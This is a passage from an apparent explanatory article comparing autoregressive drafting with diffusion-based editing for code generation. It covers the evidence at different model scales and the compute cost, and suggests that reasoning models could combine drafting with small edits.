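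Drafting already works in the strongest models available, while the evidence for editing code comes mainly from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Diffusion models have been scaled up furthest beyond that size, but Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet trained one with the parameters, computation and data of a frontier autoregressive model. By one estimate, diffusion models needed 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to reach the same predictive quality, though later work has made training more efficient.

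For now, drafting is the better choice for difficult problems, where the model may need to change its whole approach. Editing looks most useful as an addition to drafting. A reasoning model could write a full draft in its trace, edit it while the changes are small, and start again only when the approach is wrong.
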